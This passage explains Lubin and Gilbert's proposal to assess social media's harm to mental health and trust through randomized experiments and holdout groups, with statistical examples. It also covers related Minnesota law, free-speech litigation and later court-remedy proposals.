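The type of experiment would depend on the change. For a big new feature, the company would survey people during the feature's first limited release. Most changes are too small to test one by one, so a team would keep a "holdout" group of users who get none of its updates, and compare their health scores with everyone else's at least once a quarter. A company could also keep one holdout for the entire product. This method is the easiest to adopt, but it can't identify which update caused the harm. If scores fell, the company would go back to the last version that had passed.

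A product's duties would grow with its number of users. A product with 1 million monthly users would need a plan for measuring harm, and one with 10 million would have to collect data. Enforceable assessments would be quarterly for products with at least 50 million users and monthly for those with at least 100 million. Reviewers with no financial stake, probably from universities or nonprofits, would analyze the results. Raw data would stay on the company's systems, and the public would see only the findings for whole groups.

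### A hypothetical test

Suppose a company tests a change to its feed. Compared with people who have the old feed, people who get the new one spend 3% more time on the platform but score an average of 0.05 standard deviations lower on a well-being survey. That drop is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. A company that looked only at engagement would release the change.

Reviewers can detect the harm more easily when more people answer. With *n* answers in each group, the standard error of the difference (how far chance typically moves it) is √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

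| Answers per group | Standard error | 95% range for the effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0045 | −0.059 to −0.041 | Plain harm |
| 2,000 | 0.032 | −0.112 to +0.012 | Could be chance |

An experiment with 2,000 answers per group would detect an effect of this size only about a third of the time. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 6,300 answers per group. Large platforms can collect that many from their users as a whole, even if few people respond, but getting enough from small subgroups is harder. If girls aged 11 to 13 gave 2% of the answers, a survey with 100,000 answers per group would have only 2,000 from them. Lubin and Gilbert cite research that found some of the largest effects at that age, and they call for extra sampling of at-risk subgroups. But many platforms officially ban children under 13, so some of these girls would be missing from the data or listed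 under a false age.

The same arithmetic explains why holdout groups are used. If ten updates each lowered well-being by 0.005, separate tests would probably miss all ten effects, because each is about the size of the standard error even with 100,000 answers per group. If the effects add up, a comparison with people who received none of the updates would show the full drop of 0.05.

The numbers don't determine whether a drop of 0.05 is bad enough to justify giving up a 3% gain in time spent. Under the proposal, the rules would have to define how large an effect triggers action, but the white paper doesn't specify a size.

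### What the authors' own experiments found

The white paper also describes two sets of randomized experiments that Fellow Americans, Lubin's nonprofit, set up like the campaign ad tests. In late 2020 and early 2021, the group tested videos that urged people to follow Covid guidance. Some of the most persuasive showed nurses describing emergency rooms and how rule-breakers had made things worse, but they also lowered viewers' trust in other people. Later versions about people who had helped were still persuasive without reducing trust in the same way.

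In February 2021 the team and Swayable, the ad-testing company, tested 25 Super Bowl commercials. Viewers' opinions of a brand's social effects correlated strongly (0.87) with their intention to buy from it. Some ads raised trust and others lowered it, and the effect on some measures of trust in institutions ranged from neutral to slightly negative. The researchers say the last result needs replication.

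These results show that a single video can change how people answer a trust question right after watching it. The authors expect such effects to fade with time, and the white paper doesn't say how large they are. The experiments tested individual videos, but the proposal is about ranking systems. To test those, researchers would need the access to platforms that the proposal calls for.

### Disputed causes

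Scientists disagree about whether social media causes much of the harm that critics attribute to it. Lubin and Gilbert (2023) acknowledge this dispute in their white paper, *How to Assess Platform Impact on Mental Health and Civic Norms*. It had intensified in May 2023, when the US Surgeon General blamed platforms for harm to mental health. Lubin and Gilbert are inconsistent on the point, writing in one place that research has "convincingly demonstrated" effects on mental health and trust, and in another that the existence of harm "remains highly contested".

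Under the proposal, experiments would show which products do harm, and companies whose products do none would face no new limits. This is a good reply to the objection that the evidence so far is mostly correlational. But the experiments would only test whether one version of a product is worse for its users than another. They could not establish whether social media as a whole made a generation of teenagers unhappy, which is the broader question in the public debate.

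Harm that spreads between people is also hard to measure with experiments on individuals. If a new feed makes some students crueler, their classmates with the old feed suffer as well, and the difference between the two groups shrinks. Video makers who change their style to suit the new feed also change what the holdout group sees. Structural harm, as Lubin and Gilbert define it, works through this kind of feedback, so their experiments could underestimate it. Companies could reduce the problem by changing the feed for whole cities or regions, but they would then have far fewer independent units to compare. Lubin and Gilbert mention that platforms often release features in particular places first, but they don't discuss using those releases to address this problem.

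### Effects that build up slowly

A two-week experiment will miss harm that takes two years to develop. Lubin and Gilbert therefore propose further tests after release, much as drug companies run trials in stages. Quarterly comparisons with holdout groups would also catch some slower effects.

That helps only if the holdout lasts long enough. If each quarter's version is compared only with the previous quarter's, users' well-being can fall a little every quarter while the platform passes every test. Keeping some users on an old version for years would reveal the decline, but that version would eventually be unlike anything other people use. Comparing new versions with old ones also doesn't measure the harm the product was already doing. If a feed was addictive before the first test, a company could keep it that way and pass.

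### Choosing the measure

Every measure in the proposal stands in for what people care about, as clicks did for persuasion in Obama's 2008 campaign. Two questions about mood can't capture a person's mental health, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. If a new feed drove away its unhappiest users, the average score of those who remained could rise. A team under pressure to pass might also learn to raise survey scores without improving anyone's life.

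Lubin and Gilbert would have experts, rather than companies, choose the measures. The experts could combine several measures and revise them as evidence came in. Lubin and Gilbert would also compare groups as they were first assigned, so in principle reviewers could follow up people who had stopped using the platform, though the white paper doesn't explain how.

Expert selection protects better against manipulation than against disagreement about values. Lubin and Gilbert call mental health and trust apolitical, yet more trust isn't always good, since people can trust a swindler or a corrupt official. In their own Covid videos, nurses' accounts persuaded people to take precautions but also made them trust each other less. Lubin and Gilbert believe the precautions were worth the loss of trust in a pandemic, but a reviewer who looked only at the trust score would have counted the videos as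 harmful.

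## How could the proposal become regulation, and what has Lubin done since 2023?

Lubin and Gilbert would ideally have Congress, an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, outside researchers and the companies' own designers work together to turn their proposal into American regulation. In a July 2023 article for Lawfare, a website about law and national security, Lubin argued for the smaller step of having regulators use the results of experiments that companies already run. The Berkman Klein Center's *How Tech Regulation Can Leverage Product Experimentation Results* (2023) quotes him calling access to these results "a simple, powerful step toward effective transparency".

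Large platforms run hundreds of experiments a week and rarely publish the results, according to *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* (Thorburn, Stray and Bengani, 2024). Documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook describe a few of these experiments. One compared engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed, and another removed most of the platform's protections against abuse.

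### What regulators would see and do

The white paper details how outside review might work. The people handling users' data would not know which product or question they were helping to test. Only a small research group would be able to compare the results with those of a control group, and an accredited body would oversee it. The researchers would publish their findings much as they would those of a health trial, with a summary for the public.

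If a product crossed the agreed limit for harm, regulators would track the company's attempts to fix it and escalate the case if those failed. A new ranking algorithm would need testing, but a new button color would not.

Under this proposal, reviewers would compare groups of users without judging any posts. Content rules, by contrast, require a moderator to read a post before deciding whether to remove it. Lubin and Gilbert apply the idea to the *New York Times*, though they doubt it is big enough to qualify. Its reporters could write whatever they liked, but the software that chooses which stories appear at the top of the app could face a review.

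In their June 2023 article for Tech Policy Press, Lubin and Gilbert compared this approach with the European Union's Digital Services Act. The act requires platforms with more than 45 million EU users to assess their risks every year, including risks to public health and to children, and to undergo independent audits. Lubin and Gilbert called this reasonable but expected it to miss most structural harm, because the act doesn't require companies to measure mental health or specify how. They compared it to giving researchers the outcomes of a drug trial without saying who took the drug.

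Thorburn and colleagues think the act probably lets researchers demand the results of past experiments, but researchers can't easily request results from experiments they don't know about. A US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would give approved researchers access to company data. Lubin and Gilbert liked its system for approving researchers, but the draft did not mention experiments. The bill had stalled in the Senate by 2024.

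European regulators have since gone further than Lubin and Gilbert expected. In February 2026 the EU announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health* (2026). If that finding stands, regulators can act against a harmful design without the health experiments Lubin and Gilbert wanted.

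### Minnesota's disclosure law

A Minnesota law passed in 2024 already requires platforms to publish a description of every experiment on 1,000 or more users, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes. Platforms must also report how each version changed people's viewing of, or engagement with, certain kinds of content, such as posts that users consider high or low quality. The law's starting date is 1 July 2025, and the state's attorney general is responsible for enforcing it (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Enforcement Authority*, 2024). Users have no right to sue under the law.

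There is no evidence that Lubin had any part in this law, and it differs from his proposal. It makes results public instead of giving them to a group of reviewers, and it doesn't require companies to measure health, so a company that never asks users how they feel has nothing to report about it. The threshold of 1,000 users also covers tests too small to detect subtle harm. With 500 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.063 standard deviations, which is larger than the drop of 0.05 in the earlier hypothetical test.

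The volume of reports is another problem, because a platform that runs 200 qualifying experiments a week would publish more than 10,000 a year, and somebody would have to find the important ones. A 2025 report from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, which has to enforce the law, includes a section headed "Broad reporting requirements have often not had a material impact".

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued to stop the law the day before it took effect. No ruling is known. Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, an act on children's accounts, has since amended the law's disclosure section but keeps the general duty to publish information.

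### Free speech

NetChoice (2025) argues that the Minnesota law violates the First Amendment because it makes companies publish things they would not otherwise say and lets the state pressure them over how they rank posts. Lubin and Gilbert had expected such objections and replied that companies could adopt their system voluntarily, that other countries could require it, and that American law could require only reporting and rely on bad publicity to change companies' behavior. The Minnesota case shows that even a reporting rule can be challenged in court.

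Lubin and Gilbert also believe a binding limit could survive a court challenge. American courts are more likely to accept a restriction on speech if the government has a compelling reason for it and restricts no more than necessary. The two consider protecting the mental health of millions of people such a reason, and their limits would apply only after an experiment had shown harm.

They also argue that Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, doesn't cover ranking if ranking is the company's own speech. That might expose companies to more lawsuits, but it doesn't make a limit on ranking constitutional, because the First Amendment protects a company's own speech.

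A health test is also less neutral about content than it looks. If news about wars makes people sad, a feed with more war news would score worse, and the company might have to withdraw that feed. The rule would then have pushed a subject out of people's feeds even though no official had read any posts, and a judge could reasonably call that a restriction on speech.

The courts have not settled how far this protection goes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. It left open whether a feed that only responds to users' behavior gets the same protection. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against features that companies know can have harmful effects, finding that the law probably restricted too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media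 Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

A Minnesota judge took a different view when he or she declined to dismiss the state's lawsuit against TikTok, saying that the case concerned "how the app’s features are designed to facilitate known harm", not specific content (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026). That is close to Lubin and Gilbert's distinction, but the ruling only allowed the lawsuit to continue.

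### Trade secrets, privacy and missing tests

NetChoice also says that the Minnesota law takes companies' trade secrets without paying for them and demands data from far beyond the state. Project DISCO's *Minnesota Bills Miss the Mark and Could Leave Users in Dark*, an industry critique of the bills behind the law, warned that confusing rules would hold back innovation and competition. The trade-secret objection is stronger against Minnesota's law than against Lubin's proposal, because rivals can read Minnesota's public reports and copy whatever worked. Lubin's reviewers would see the details in confidence and publish only what the public needs to know about harm.

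Privacy is harder to protect. Lubin and Gilbert would tell users that they were contributing to an evaluation, but not which one. Thorburn and colleagues point out that academic ethics reviews usually require explicit consent. If reviewers had to publish sample data or detailed descriptions of small groups, Lubin and Gilbert would use differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide whether a particular person is in the data. The noise distorts results most for small groups, including the at-risk users the proposal is meant to protect.

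Thorburn and colleagues warn that companies might also stop running revealing tests if they must publish whatever they learn about their effects on society. They suggest letting outsiders start some experiments. Lubin and Gilbert's proposal partly avoids the problem because it would make the health measurements compulsory. They also suggest a log recording who made each change to a system, why, and what result would lead the company to reverse it. A team could still leave an awkward test out of the log, so auditors would need to check it against the company's own records.

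### From junk content to "Better Feeds"

In March 2024 Lubin published an essay in The Atlantic, "What to Do About the Junkification of the Internet". That month the Berkman Klein Center held a workshop on extending accountability infrastructure to large language models, with a focus on mental health. The white paper had already counted ChatGPT as a platform and suggested assessing search engines that use generative AI. It praised Anthropic for saying that its chatbot, Claude, was meant to be helpful and harmless, but said outsiders should check whether it was.

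The approach may suit chatbots better than social media in one respect. Most chatbot conversations involve one person, so harm is less likely to spread to the comparison group than on a social feed.

In August 2024 Lubin and five co-authors published a paper in the *MIT Science Policy Review* that described two ways of mapping social media regulation and their trade-offs. One co-author, Luke Thorburn, had written the article on experiments two months earlier.

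With 14 others, Thorburn and Lubin also wrote "Better Feeds", a March 2025 Knight-Georgetown Institute report on how to design and govern recommender systems. Its recommendations cover design transparency, user choices and defaults, and assessments of long-term impact. Two Minnesota bills with similar headings suggest what such rules could look like in law, though there is no evidence that any of the report's 16 contributors wrote them.

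The bills' design transparency rules would make platforms list their recommender systems, the data each one uses and how much weight each input carries, according to summaries on track.mn, a site that follows Minnesota legislation. Platforms would also publish the metrics they use to judge product teams. A parent could then learn whether a platform rewards its video feed team for keeping children watching.

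Choices and defaults should be considered together because many people never change their settings. A platform can offer a calmer feed and still steer almost everyone to the one that keeps them scrolling by making that feed the default.

For long-term assessment, the bills describe an ongoing holdout to show how algorithm changes affect "long-term user value". This recommendation is closest to Lubin's earlier work, which relied on holdouts to catch harm that builds up slowly.

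### Taking the plan to court

Also in March 2025, Lubin and nine co-authors, three of whom had worked on "Better Feeds", proposed a way to proceed without new legislation. In *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025), Lubin, Liu and colleagues noted that attorneys general in more than 40 states had sued social media companies. If the companies lost or settled, a judge could order them to measure and reduce the harm they do. *Social media harm abatement* (2025), the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the paper's publication in a scientific journal, quotes the authors' hope that a judge would use the paper as "a base template".

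A settlement could also avoid part of the free-speech problem. Tobacco companies accepted limits on marketing in their settlement with 46 states, although courts had struck down similar limits when states imposed them by law. But this requires the company's agreement. If a judge imposed the same terms after a trial, the company could raise the constitutional objections again.

The court would appoint outside researchers with access to the company's experiments, product plans and team goals. The company would keep a holdout group, usually for six or twelve months, but could exempt changes that would be unethical to withhold. The researchers would pay special attention to the heaviest users, such as the top 1% or 0.1%, and report regularly to the court.

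The plan also changes how to measure harm. In 2023 Lubin and Gilbert wanted to include questions about depression in product tests. By 2025 Lubin and his new co-authors thought such measures might not respond to short-term design changes. They would have companies track things that change sooner, such as lost sleep and bad experiences online, and leave long-term health to independent surveys. This makes the product tests more practical, but the surveys would be weaker evidence of cause because people would not be randomly assigned to different versions of a product.

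Other researchers also doubt that experiments are enough. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that feedback between people and platforms limits what randomized trials can show by themselves, as feedback does in climate science and public health.

Instagram has already run the kind of survey the plan relies on. Lubin and colleagues report these results, which became public through a lawsuit:

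| Experience in the previous seven days | Users aged 13–15 |
|---|---|
| Saw content that made them feel worse about themselves | 21% |
| Received unwanted sexually explicit content | 19% |
| Received an unwanted sexual advance | 13% |
| Were bullied | 11% |
| Saw content that showed or encouraged self-harm | 8% |
| Were offered drugs | 4% |

Lubin and colleagues contrast the survey's figure for bullying with a Facebook report that only 0.08% of views were of content that broke its rules on bullying and harassment. The two numbers conflict less than they seem to, because Facebook counted views and the survey counted people. At Facebook's rate, a teenager who looked at 1,000 posts in a week would see 0.8 rule-breaking posts on average. The survey is still more useful to a court that wants to know how many children a platform harms.

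Critics of earlier settlements say that the tobacco agreement did too little to reduce smoking, and that a settlement with opioid distributors made it harder to supply addiction medicines. Lubin and colleagues acknowledge both problems and blame them partly on negotiations that leave out experts and the public. No court is known to have adopted their plan. In February 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, testified in a California trial over addictive design, one of the disputes where such a remedy might apply.

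Alongside this work, Lubin is chief executive of the company Survey 160, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. He remains an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center, which describes him as the founder of Incite Studio, an active investor and a contributing writer for The Atlantic. Lawfare lists him as a member of the Council for Responsible Social Media, and Issue One's *Dangerous by Design* (2023) names him alongside Haugen and Porter Goss, a former Republican congressman and CIA director.
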